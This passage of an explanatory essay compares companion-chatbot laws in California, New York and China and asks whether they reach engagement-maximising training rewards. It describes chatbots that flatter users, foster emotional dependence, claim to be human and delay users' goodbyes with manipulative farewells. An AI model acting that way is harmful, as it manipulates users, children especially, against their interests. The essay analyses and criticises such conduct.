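California's SB 243 became law in October 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game. The law would cover Maren in a companion app, but probably not in a lighthouse game that keeps her to the plot.

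If a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't one. The operator must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they made crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

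None of these requirements covers the training objective. A company could train Maren to maximise messages and still comply by showing the notice and following the crisis procedure. An early draft, which LegiPlex compares with later versions, also targeted unpredictable rewards and chatbots that encourage more engagement, but lawmakers removed those provisions before the bill passed.

New York's S-3008C, enacted before SB 243 in 2025, has similar transparency and safety provisions, according to *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). Like SB 243, it covers what operators disclose and how they respond to danger, and it leaves them free to choose their rewards.

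Vecchione and colleagues argue that such rules intervene in the wrong place, because crisis procedures respond to particular messages, while the reliance they studied grew over weeks of ordinary use. One participant couldn't remember how it began and noticed it only when a conversation upset them. The user who discusses the weather with Maren every night would never trigger a crisis referral. The researchers want to hold companies accountable for product design and the incentives behind it.

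### California's rules for children

California moved closer to this with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that even OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors, but operators don't have to follow most of its own duties until July 1, 2027.

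The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing certain things to users under 18. Several match the behaviour that an engagement reward might encourage:

- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context
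- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

The chatbot also must not claim to be human or capable of emotion. When the user is a child, an operator would therefore have to override any consistency reward that favours Maren insisting she is human. By default, sessions are limited to one hour and a child's total use to two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. They cap the total gain from pressure, but 20 minutes into a session reply B would still score higher than reply A.

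An earlier version of the bill came closer to regulating the reward. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood that June, quotes a definition of "sycophantic" as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Under this wording, a company's reasons for training a chatbot to flatter could have mattered. The enacted definition depends only on whether the praise is excessive for the context.

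Under the enacted rule's narrower wording, nobody has to prove why Maren flatters, which is an advantage because transcripts can't show it. The weakness is the word "context". Lord Ambrose's praise is proportionate for a courtier in a comedy but excessive as a reply to a 14-year-old who has asked about her essay, and the operator has to tell the difference in the middle of a scene.

The law also requires operators to assess the risks of a chatbot's design before releasing it, and to have independent auditors check their compliance. An assessor who reads "design" broadly could examine what the training rewards, but the law doesn't require this. The rules on flattery and breaks protect adults only if an operator chooses to treat every user as a child instead of checking ages.

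### China's rule about goals

China's rules come closest to the objective. They took effect on July 15, 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and most of them protect adults as well as children.

According to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into addiction or dependence. Article 8 covers results, prohibiting providers from catering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

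Other articles cover notices, minors and crises, much as California does. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. If a user is in danger of suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave, and forbids the provider from delaying this by continuing the conversation. All five of Jessie's manipulative farewells would probably break this rule. The article does not mention training but may affect it. If the app closes as soon as the user says goodbye, a reward that counts further messages cannot reinforce replies that delay the exit, though the model could still learn to delay the goodbye itself.

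A "service goal" is different from a reward, however. A company that rewards session length could describe its goal as enjoyment, and regulators would have to decide whether the reward amounts to a goal of dependence. They have some ways to inspect these systems, because the measures require providers to audit how their algorithms work and to submit a safety assessment when they launch a service or reach a million registered users. In City-Yuwa's translation, the listed focus areas for the assessment include training data and how long people use the service, but not rewards. The law firm Latham & Watkins points to separate rules from March 2026 that require expert review of certain high-risk AI work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health.

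Unless another law sets its own penalty, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) for serious violations and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, so the power to suspend a service is the stronger threat.

To enforce Article 10 against a company that trains on engagement, an inspector would need to see the reward formula as well as transcripts. They would need the instructions to annotators and the metric the company uses to choose which version to release, because either can also introduce a preference for endless conversation.
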